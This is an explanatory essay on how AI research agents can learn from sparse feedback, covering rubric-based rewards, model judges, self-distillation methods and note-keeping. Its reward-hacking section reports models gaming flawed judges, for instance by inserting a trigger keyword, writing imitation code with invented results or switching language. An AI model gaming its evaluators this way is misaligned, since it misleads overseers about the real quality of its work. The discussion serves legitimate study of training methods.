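A judge can also seem better than it is if it is tested only on bad work. Both papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. To find out, they would need to test the reviewers on good papers as well.

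### Rubrics scored by a model

Model judges are cheap enough to score every attempt in a large training run, but a model asked for a single overall score may respond to length or polish. A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller ones. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the method works as follows:

1. A strong model reads a question and a good reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for judging answers to that question.
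2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels correspond to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. A cheaper model judges the answers, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards.

In the most transparent version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

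where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for the research agent might include keeping training and test data separate (essential), comparing the result with a well-tuned baseline (important), labelling the figures (optional) and not overstating the conclusions (a pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9, so a report that lacks only the baseline scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

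Gunjal and colleagues got the best results overall when they showed the judge the rubric and let it choose one score from 1 to 10. They compared several kinds of reward on 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
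| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics clearly helped, and model-written rubrics were about as good as human-written ones when the model had a reference answer. A new research question has no reference answer, so the fairest comparison for the research agent is between the first and third rows, which still show a large improvement.

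In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so part of these HealthBench gains could come from answers suited to that particular judge. This can't explain their smaller gain, up to 7% in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test.

A rubric is most useful for faults that someone can describe in advance. A report on a trivial question could meet every criterion above. The company could add "the question is important", but the judge would then have to make the difficult judgment that the rubric was meant to replace. A program should check any criterion it can, such as the separation of training and test data. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which a mix of automatic checks and rubric scores worked better than either alone.

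### How an agent learns its judge's mistakes

A judge's errors can be random or systematic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if, for a given true quality, it does not depend on the question or the answer. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. An agent can learn to cause systematic errors, for example by including the keyword, but not random ones.

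Random errors mostly slow learning down. If a judge approves a fraction ρ⁺ of failures and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of successes, a true success gets an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a failure gets ρ⁺. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

which is 0.8 if both rates are 10% and 0.6 if both are 20%. As long as J is positive, better work still gets a higher reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that in this case random noise mainly changes how long learning takes. For an agent with 25 attempts a year, that can still make learning impractically slow.

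Systematic errors change what the agent learns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a model judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random noise

Averaging scores over many attempts removes noise but not bias. Training raises the score by whatever route is easiest, and it is often easier to write answers that benefit from the bias than to write better ones.

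Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a program that checked decimal sums. With moderate random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stalled, because the models learned to include the word and got full reward whether or not the sum was right. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell almost to zero. The models had started writing imitation code, followed by an invented result.

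Wrongly rejecting good work was less harmful than wrongly accepting bad work. One model whose checker rejected every correct answer in English learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A checker's average error rate also predicted the harm poorly. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided checker still led to worse results, because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

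Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic, so they knew the truth at every step, but the errors were artificial. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a real model judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using rubric scores from either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test questions in each subject. Three much stronger models graded the answers, and their grades were not used in training.

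Mahmoud and colleagues then calculated what share of the criteria that each judge had newly started to credit were rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10% of all medical criteria. Although that is a different measure, the comparison shows that testing a judge only on answers from an untrained model can be misleading.

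On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. The judge most often erred by giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. It also accepted answers that were on the right topic but did not make the required claim.

The better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were also incomplete. The three stronger models chose the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing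 what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

These results come from a small model and a weak judge, with one training run per setting, and the final graders were also models. They are strong evidence that this kind of exploitation happens, but the exact percentages would differ for other models. Researchers have since proposed remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. Rubric Dropout (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at every step, so the agent never trains on the same rubric twice.

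A company can also keep a second judge that it doesn't use for training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test in which a stronger model from a different family regrades the agent's answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's stay flat, the agent is probably learning to score well with the training judge without improving its answers. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a perfect checker on every tenth training step was mostly enough to get stalled models learning again, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. Senior researchers are far from perfect checkers, but the company would still do better to spread their limited time over a sample of model-judged practice work than to spend it all on final reports.

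### Comparing attempts with one another

People often find it easier to compare two reports than to grade either one. Comparisons can also be informative when successes are rare. If the agent fails nine times in ten, another failure provides little information, but learning which of two failed reports is better may provide a full bit if either is equally likely to be better. Ranking 25 projects from best to worst could provide up to 84 bits, compared with 11.7 bits from 25 pass-or-fail verdicts at that success rate.

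This would take the judges at least 84 comparisons, and they would have to remember or reread the reports. The ranking would provide much less information in practice, because reports of similar quality are the hardest to tell apart. It also wouldn't show whether the year's best project was any good, so the judges would still have to grade a few projects.

Comparisons are most reliable when both attempts address the same question. If the questions differ, one report may be better only because its question was easier. For the research agent, using the same question means running the project twice, in addition to reading the reports.

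In large-scale training, developers usually collect many comparisons and train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. Gunjal and colleagues warn that these models tend to pick up on superficial features, such as length, formatting and annotators' habits. However, Mahmoud and colleagues learned what their rubrics had missed from comparisons made without a rubric. Training with either rubrics or comparisons and using the other as a check makes it harder for the agent to satisfy both by accident.

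### Users' reactions and early signs

Users judge an agent's work all the time without being asked. They accept a code completion in Cursor, rewrite a paragraph, or ask for an analysis again. This feedback costs almost nothing per attempt to collect because users give it while doing their own work. A correction is more useful than an acceptance because it identifies the faulty part and usually contains a better version.

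Users can correct only the faults they notice. Someone who asks for an analysis because they can't do it themselves may accept a wrong one, and training on acceptances would then favour work that looks right, whether or not it is. Silence is also ambiguous, because the user may be satisfied, too busy to complain, or about to stop using the product.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel imagines an agent that works with a user for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the model absorbs what it learned that week. This would take little effort, but the model would also absorb any bad habits it picked up in a good week, and it would learn nothing from a bad week, although failures often contain the clearest lessons. The company could reduce both problems by asking the user which parts of the week's work helped.

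When results arrive late, a company can look for an early sign that tends to correlate with them. A new product's repeat sales after a month may predict whether it will survive two years. For a research project, the company might check whether another team can reproduce the result within a week, or whether colleagues are using it after a month.

Early signs can be useful even if they are often wrong. Suppose an attempt takes two years to succeed or fail, both outcomes are equally likely, and a sign after one month matches the final result 80% of the time. An agent that makes an attempt each month could collect 24 signs in two years. Together they would provide up to 6.7 bits of information, compared with one bit from a single final result.

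It is hard to confirm that the early sign agrees with the late result 80% of the time. With 25 finished cases to check against, the standard error is eight percentage points, and a company that waits two years for results may not have 25 cases. Training on the sign can also destroy the agreement. If the company rewards repeat sales, the agent may learn to produce them with large discounts that don't improve the late result. *RubricArmor* cites a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues that found the same pattern in models trained on predicted human preferences. Beyond a certain point, more training against the prediction lowered the models' scores from a more trustworthy model, which the researchers treated as the truth. The company therefore needs to keep checking the early sign against new late results for as long as the agent trains on it.

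### Predictions recorded in advance

An agent can also get feedback from events that nobody has to judge. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) advises junior researchers to make explicit predictions, check how accurate they were, and set aside time to work out what they missed. He argues that one can learn much more from an attempt than whether it succeeded. It may take months to find out whether a research idea was good, but an experiment within the project often gives a result in hours or days.

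The research agent could follow this advice literally. Before each experiment, it would write down a prediction and a probability, such as a 70% chance that removing duplicates from the training data will lower accuracy by more than two points. A program would store the prediction where the agent cannot edit it, and compare it with the result. With 20 checkable predictions per project, the agent would get 500 results a year instead of 25. This adds little work, because the agent has to run most of these experiments anyway.

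A standard way to score a prediction is

penalty = −log₂ q

where q is the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. If it said 70%, the penalty is 0.51 when the event happens and 1.74 when it doesn't. On average, the agent gets the lowest penalty by stating the probability it really believes, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence.

The 500 results are not independent, because one wrong assumption about a dataset could spoil ten predictions in the same project. If predictions within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 results provide about as much information as 500/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or 104, independent ones, which is still about four times the number of verdicts.

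Recording predictions beforehand can help people learn much more from a handful of verdicts. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, which ended with two rejected papers, 12 coauthors answered a survey about how the agents would do before seeing any results. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, but the agents completed all the engineering. Seven of 11 expected them to cherry-pick results, but a review of the logs found no sign of it. Comparing the predictions with what happened showed the coauthors which of their beliefs about agents to revise.

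The review is the difficult part for an agent. A wrong prediction shows that the agent misunderstood something, but the agent may draw the wrong lesson from a correct score unless it works out whether the cause was bad luck, a mistake in the experiment or a false belief.

An agent can also predict results well and still do poor research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested rejected promising ideas after weak experiments, but they would have scored well if they had predicted that those experiments would fail. An agent rewarded for accuracy would have a reason to choose experiments with obvious results, or to make easy predictions, such as that its script will run. Yet the most valuable experiments are often those whose results nobody can predict. The company should use the scores to improve the agent's understanding of experiments. When judging which projects to pursue, it should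 either choose the prediction questions itself or leave the scores out.

Nanda also suggests predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it, and studying the cases where the two differ. The research agent could do this by predicting the senior researchers' verdict and main objections before they read its report. Each objection it failed to predict would teach it something specific about their standards. It could do the same with a project proposal before spending two weeks on the project. If the researchers can judge a one-page proposal in ten minutes, 100 proposals a year would take them about 17 hours, much less than reading 25 reports. The agent would get far more practice at choosing questions, although the feedback would be based on what the researchers expect from a project rather than on its results.

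## Turning written feedback into a change in the agent

Over a year of projects, the research agent gets 25 verdicts, along with failed commands, wrong predictions and pages of objections from the senior researchers. If the agent only reads this feedback, it will probably repeat its mistakes in the next project, because reading changes neither its instructions nor its weights. The instructions are easy to change because they are also text, but the weights are harder. Written feedback doesn't specify which of several billion numbers to adjust, or by how much.

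### What an explanation adds to a score

Suppose a researcher rejects a project on medical records, commenting that the same patients appear in the training and test data. A model that knows what test data are for can work out from this comment that the records should be split by patient. One comment is enough because pretraining already gave the model most of the knowledge it needs to understand the comment.

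Error messages can be just as specific. In an example coding exercise from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the environment reports a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. The program scores zero, but so would one that ran too slowly or solved the wrong problem.

### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method by Hübotter and colleagues, builds on this ability. It uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given the feedback.

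1. The student makes several attempts at a question.
2. The environment returns feedback on each attempt, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the program adds it as a sample solution.
3. The teacher rereads the original attempt without writing a new one, and computes a probability for every token that could have come next at each position.
4. The program adjusts the weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

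The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y before t) )

where x is the question, y the attempt and f the feedback. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible tokens. It measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero only if they are identical. The program holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update. Otherwise it could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

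The resulting update has the form of a policy gradient in which every possible token has its own advantage:

A = log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

For example, the agent is writing code to divide the medical records and has just written "split by". To keep the example small, only three tokens can come next. The feedback is the comment about patients.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Student after one update |
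|---|---|---|---|---|
| row | 70% | 10% | −1.95 | 47% |
| patient | 20% | 80% | +1.39 | 40% |
| date | 10% | 10% | 0 | 14% |

The loss at this position is 1.08. The last column assumes a step of size 1 on the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. "Date" gains a little because some of the probability taken from "row" goes to it, and later updates would bring it back to 10%. If the agent had written "row" and failed, GRPO could at most have made "row" less likely, along with every other token in the attempt, but it could not have favoured "patient" over "date".

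When the feedback is irrelevant, the teacher's probabilities barely differ from the student's, so the update changes little. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. The teacher's and student's probabilities differed mainly on the few tokens that set the end of the range.

Rereading an attempt takes much less time than writing one, so each SDPO step takes only slightly longer than a GRPO step. SDPO can also learn from a single attempt if the feedback is text. But it needs a teacher that changes slowly or not at all. In the coding experiments, accuracy peaked at 36.1% before training broke down when the teacher changed as fast as the student. It reached 49.3% with a teacher that followed the student slowly, and 48.8% with one that never changed.

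### Results against GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO on tasks that return only a score, using a successful attempt as feedback on failed attempts at the same question. They gave each method five hours of training on science questions and on choosing the right software tool.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
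| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, but without Olmo3's chemistry result, SDPO would lead by only about one point.

The results were better on programming, where the environment returned error messages. On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. These figures are a poor guide to performance on new problems, because the final evaluation used the training problems with a larger set of tests, half of which had already provided feedback.

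Part of the gain came from what the feedback contained. SDPO still did better than GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its advantages into one number per attempt, making them as coarse as GRPO's. They also varied the feedback, and after 60 training steps accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with sample solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. The sample solutions came from the model's own successes, so getting them requires a task that allows several attempts and a verifier that picks out the good ones, and the research agent has neither.

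The method also depends on how well the model learns in context. SDPO beat GRPO by a wide margin with the larger Qwen3 models and by a small margin with the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

Other researchers have found no advantage for SDPO over GRPO. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. SDPO averaged 38.8% over eight mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 39.6%. In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a close relative of SDPO in which the teacher was given the reference solution. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 47.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.0% for GRPO.

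Both papers propose competing methods, so their authors had less reason to tune the version they wanted to beat. A weak model might explain Li and colleagues' result, but Jiang and colleagues used the same model as Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B. The choice of task may matter more. Hübotter and colleagues deliberately chose science and tool-use tasks that the models had not been specifically trained on, and models may have more to learn from feedback on such tasks than on mathematics.

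SDPO also made answers much shorter. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, repeated itself and chose the wrong answer, while the SDPO-trained model wrote 764 and chose the right one. But shorter answers may have a drawback. A teacher that can see the answer has no reason to express doubt or correct itself. Li and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, argue that a model that copies such a teacher can stop doing either, though it needs both on unfamiliar problems.

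### Questions the model has never solved

GRPO cannot start learning a task until an attempt succeeds. SDPO can, provided that failed attempts return something to read. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine LiveCodeBench questions so hard that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving one in 64 attempts. They let the model train on one question at a time, and measured how often it found a solution within 2,750 attempts:

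| Method | Found a solution |
|---|---|
| SDPO | 53.2% |
| Repeated independent attempts | 41.5% |
| One long conversation that accumulates feedback | 35.6% |

SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other methods to reach a 22% chance of success. It also solved one question that none of the other methods solved, first succeeding on attempt 321. Its lead was smaller on 19 easier questions, where it reached 78%, compared with 72.3% for independent attempts.

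At the start of training, the teacher's accuracy was also zero on 78% of these questions, even with feedback. An error message can therefore improve an attempt long before it leads to a solution. But the research agent would need almost 13 years for 321 attempts, so the result is more relevant to parts of a project that a program can rerun, such as a training script that keeps crashing.

### Learning from demonstrations

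*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses an expert's demonstration in place of feedback. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the student writes an answer without seeing the demonstration, then learns to match the probabilities on that answer from a teacher that has read it. The usual alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce the demonstration word for word.

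On tool-use questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool 42% of the time without a demonstration and every time with one. The model given a demonstration, which serves as the teacher in SDFT, also stayed closer to the original model than a model after supervised fine-tuning did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this is why SDFT causes less forgetting.

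They then trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in turn. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated once training moved on to the next. With SDFT, the model learned all three and largely kept them. The researchers acknowledge that the model still loses some older abilities. Three skills are also few compared with what an agent might have to learn in a year of work.

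In another experiment, the model learned from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its input | 91% | 100% |

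An indirect question might be "Which countries needed humanitarian aid that year?", which doesn't name a disaster. After SDFT, the model could use the facts almost as well as if they had been in its input.

As with SDPO, larger models benefited more. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning, but SDFT was four points better at 7 billion weights and seven points better at 14 billion. SDFT used about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. Some students copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...". Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed most of these by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss.

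Later work questions how far the advantage extends. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning learn a single task about equally well, and that self-distillation must give up some accuracy on a task to improve retention. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete target, which favours learning new things over keeping old ones.

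### Distilling a whole session

The teacher's extra information could also be the record of a long session. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel proposes training a model to make the same predictions on real tasks as a copy that has a whole session in its context. He argues this is better than training the model to predict the transcript, because people don't improve at a job by memorising every day of it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with the disaster articles, further pretraining on the text was by far the worst method, which supports his argument.

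For their experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues generated questions and answers totaling about five times the length of the articles. A company would likewise have to turn a week of work into a set of practice tasks, and a lesson will not reach the weights unless it affects at least one of them. If the research agent discovers that a dataset contains errors, for example, at least one task has to involve that dataset. The relevant part of the record must also fit in the teacher's input.

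Feedback from users fits the same scheme. Suppose a user answers a long report with "just the numbers, please". The teacher rereads the report alongside that reply, and the student learns to write what would have suited the user the first time. The talk *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) described training on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations between users and chatbots. It also gave an early example of a model that adapts to one user as their preferences change. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) mentions OpenClaw-RL, a system for this kind of hindsight-guided distillation, as an accessible way to build chatbots that learn a user's behaviour from unstructured interactions. These examples suggest that a system can use raw conversations, but they don't establish how many a user must have before the model noticeably improves.

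### Regenerating the attempt or rewriting the instructions

MulFeRL, Li and colleagues' own method, uses feedback only when every attempt in a group has failed. A model summarises the main problem and how to fix it, and the agent tries again with this summary in its reasoning. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO can train the agent on the difference between the successes and the failures. If all succeed, MulFeRL trains the agent to prefer them to the earlier failures. If all fail, the agent gets more feedback. If it runs out of tries, its weights stay the same.

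With Qwen2.5-7B, MulFeRL averaged 46.3% over the eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 30.2% for the untrained model. Because the weights change only after the verifier has confirmed an improvement, bad advice usually just leads to extra attempts. But the method requires a task the agent can repeat immediately, and the research agent's projects take two weeks.

A company can also leave the weights alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve an agent's written instructions:

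1. The agent tries a few tasks, and the program keeps its reasoning, the output of its tools, the scores and any comments from the evaluator.
2. A language model reads this record and rewrites the instructions.
3. The agent repeats the tasks. If its score has risen, the program tests the new instructions on a larger validation set.
4. The program picks a version to revise next from those that hold the best score on at least one validation task.

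The last step keeps unusual but promising versions available for further revision. When the program instead always revised the version with the best overall score, the average gain on four benchmarks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. The resulting instructions can be quite specific. Under one set, if a search has found the population of a small parish but the question is about a wider region, the agent should search for the region next.

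Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which had 24,000 attempts per benchmark, using Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts with GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
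| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |

GEPA did much better on tasks where a good rule of thumb helps, such as deciding what to search for next. It did worse than GRPO on AIME, probably because competition mathematics depends more on practised skill than on rules that fit in a prompt. Patel doubts more generally that notes can pass on a skill, and compares the idea to a series of students who each try the saxophone for the first time and leave written advice for the next.

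GEPA used most of its attempts to choose between versions of the instructions. On one benchmark, it needed only six training attempts to match GRPO's best validation score, but counting validation, it needed at least 243 attempts on every benchmark. The research agent would finish six projects in three months, but 243 would take nearly ten years. It could reflect on each project as GEPA does, but the company would have to test the new instructions on something quicker, such as old projects with known faults.

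### Whether these methods still need a verifier

Patel argues that self-distillation needs no outside reward, only a model that can learn the right things in context. He is right that SDPO's loss contains no score, but it measures only how closely the student matches the teacher, so it can fall to zero even when the teacher has learned a false lesson. If the senior researcher had misread the medical project and blamed the dates, the teacher might have given "date" a probability of 80%, and training would have taught the agent to split by date just as efficiently.

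Hübotter and colleagues note that SDPO's advantages are biased because they depend on how the model interprets the feedback. This bias does not average out, just as a judge's systematic errors do not. They also warn that a model may fail to learn from uninformative or misleading feedback.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments in which the lessons had already been checked. SDPO's error messages came from a test suite, which was also used to select its sample solutions. SDFT's demonstrations came from experts or from datasets with known answers, and MulFeRL and GEPA keep only changes that raise a score. Training on raw conversations is the clearest exception, but its results are preliminary. The experiments therefore support only the claim that an agent can learn from explanations without a score for each attempt if the explanations are reliable.

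Even a correct explanation can teach the wrong lesson if it reveals too much. Ronak Malde, who founded the continual-learning company Trajectory, gives an example in the talk that AI Engineer wrote up. A user cannot log in, and the teacher is given the hint that a login token has expired. A student trained to match this teacher may start to assume that tokens have expired without investigating. Trajectory has a language model rewrite the hint as advice to inspect the logs, so the agent still has to find the cause.

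A company can also check the lesson in a piece of feedback when nobody can verify the attempt itself. The agent can test the comment about patients as it would test for duplicates, by retraining one model on a corrected split. The company should train on the comment only if performance drops. An objection that the question was trivial can't be tested this way. To avoid teaching the agent one researcher's mistaken taste, the company could train on the objection only if two researchers raise it independently, or keep it in the agent's instructions, where a person can read and delete it.

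### Feedback after the first error

The student's attempt stays fixed while the teacher rereads it. In the ten-step project with the faulty data split, the teacher's probabilities are useful up to step three. After that, it is evaluating later steps of a project that has already failed. Jiang and colleagues call this prefix failure, which they define as a point from which almost no continuation can reach the right answer without going back.

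At such a point, the teacher divides its probability between continuing the mistaken reasoning and turning back with a word such as "Wait". To recover, the student would have to learn each word of the correction, starting with "Wait". But the student's text continues the mistake instead, so at the next position the teacher again favours "Wait". The student is repeatedly trained on the first word of the correction and never on the rest. This still helps if the student can finish the correction by itself.

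*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the problem by letting a teacher take over the student's mathematics solutions at different points. In solutions that ended up wrong, the later the teacher took over, the less often it reached the right answer. The method therefore trains on the whole response if the student succeeded and only on the first part if it failed. This requires knowing which attempts failed.

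To fix this problem, Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the student's attempt. The teacher reads the original and, in self-distillation, the reference solution, then writes a corrected version that stays close to the student's approach. The student trains on that version. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average on the five mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 50.1%, about one point above GRPO. Training took about as long as before because the rewritten solutions were shorter. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists other fixes, including cutting attempts off at a fixed length and mixing the teacher's words with the student's during generation.

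Patel thinks that rewriting can fix the problem. It probably can for a mathematics solution, which consists entirely of the model's own words. But the record of a research project also contains experimental results, and a new data split at step three would have changed those results. A teacher that rewrote steps four to ten would have to invent the new results, and the student would learn from invented data. Getting real results would require running the project again from step three, which takes more than a week.

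Cutting off the attempt suits the research agent better. If the company can locate the first serious error, it can train on the record up to that step and discard the rest. The agent can still learn the lesson about the data split, though it learns nothing from the later steps.

### Self-distillation on long agent tasks

In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues left long agent tasks to future work. By the middle of the year, Malde had reported that the method became unstable on them. With a model of about 120 billion parameters and attempts of 50 to 100 tool calls, accuracy fluctuated, results varied from run to run, and the model began to format its tool calls incorrectly. It also used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often as training went on, until it kept reconsidering and made little progress. Prefix failure would produce this pattern.

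To address this, Trajectory measures how far the teacher and student diverge at each step and gives less weight to steps where the attempt has gone off course. If the agent later recovers, those steps count again, so Trajectory loses less than it would by cutting the attempt off. Another remedy combines a teacher that has the full hint with one that has only half of it, which makes the student less likely to learn behaviour that depends on knowing the answer.

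Malde says that with these changes the 120-billion-parameter model did better than reinforcement learning on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks that often take more than 100 tool calls. He gave no scores and did not describe the reinforcement learning he compared it with, and his company sells this kind of training. His account of the failures is more credible than his account of the success, because he had no commercial reason to invent the failures and they match the predictions of Jiang and colleagues. His company still trains in batches after the work is done, so its agents do not yet learn while they work.

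## Keeping the lesson in context, notes or weights

The research agent has learned from a senior researcher's comment that it should split medical records by patient. It can keep the lesson in its context, write it to a file, or have a training program put it into its weights. The choice affects sample efficiency, because a model can often apply a comment in its context immediately, while ordinary training may need many examples to teach the same lesson.

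| Place | Examples needed | How long the lesson lasts | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Often one | Until someone clears the context | Memory for every token | The model overlooks it among everything else |
| Notes | Often one | As long as the company keeps the file | Rereading the notes for each task | The agent words it badly or doesn't find it |
| Weights | Usually many | Until later training overwrites it | Training and testing each new version | The update damages other skills |

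A lesson kept in notes can fail at several steps. If the agent writes a useful note 80% of the time, finds it in 70% of the cases where it applies, and follows it 90% of the time, the lesson works in only about half of those cases. A note about a particular dataset is easy to find because the agent can search for the dataset's name. A note about not giving up an idea after one weak experiment is harder to find, since an agent that is about to give up has no reason to search for it. A lesson in the weights needs no search, and it may carry over to situations the notes don't describe.

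### Patel's arithmetic

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares how much storage a model uses for each token in context and in training. When a model reads a token, each of its layers computes lists of numbers called keys and values. For every later token, the layer computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and averages the values, weighted toward those whose keys match best. The model stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

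Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of two bytes, so one token takes up

80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB

The model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, had to absorb 15 trillion training tokens:

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens = 0.075 bits per token

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, the ratio is about 35 million.

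The comparison shows how badly context scales. A KV cache for all 15 trillion training tokens would take up 4.9 exabytes, while the weights fit into 140 gigabytes. But the comparison doesn't show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in context. The model computes the cache from the text and its fixed weights, so the cache can't contain more information about the text than the text itself. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits. The rest of the 2.6 million bits cached per token are the results of calculations the model has done in advance. Counting only 17 bits per token reduces the ratio to about 230, and using Ord's estimate that a typical token carries about 3 bits, given the text before it, reduces it to 40.

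The figure for the weights is just as uncertain. Each weight takes up sixteen bits on disk, but a network can probably store only about two bits of information in it, which would raise Patel's ratio to 280 million. The 0.075 bits are also an average over an enormous amount of text, much of it repetitive. A company that fine-tunes the same model on a million tokens of its own has over a million bits of weights for each new token. So a lack of storage can't explain why one comment is too little to train on. The more likely reason is that a gradient update changes the weights only slightly, and a larger update would disrupt what the model already does.

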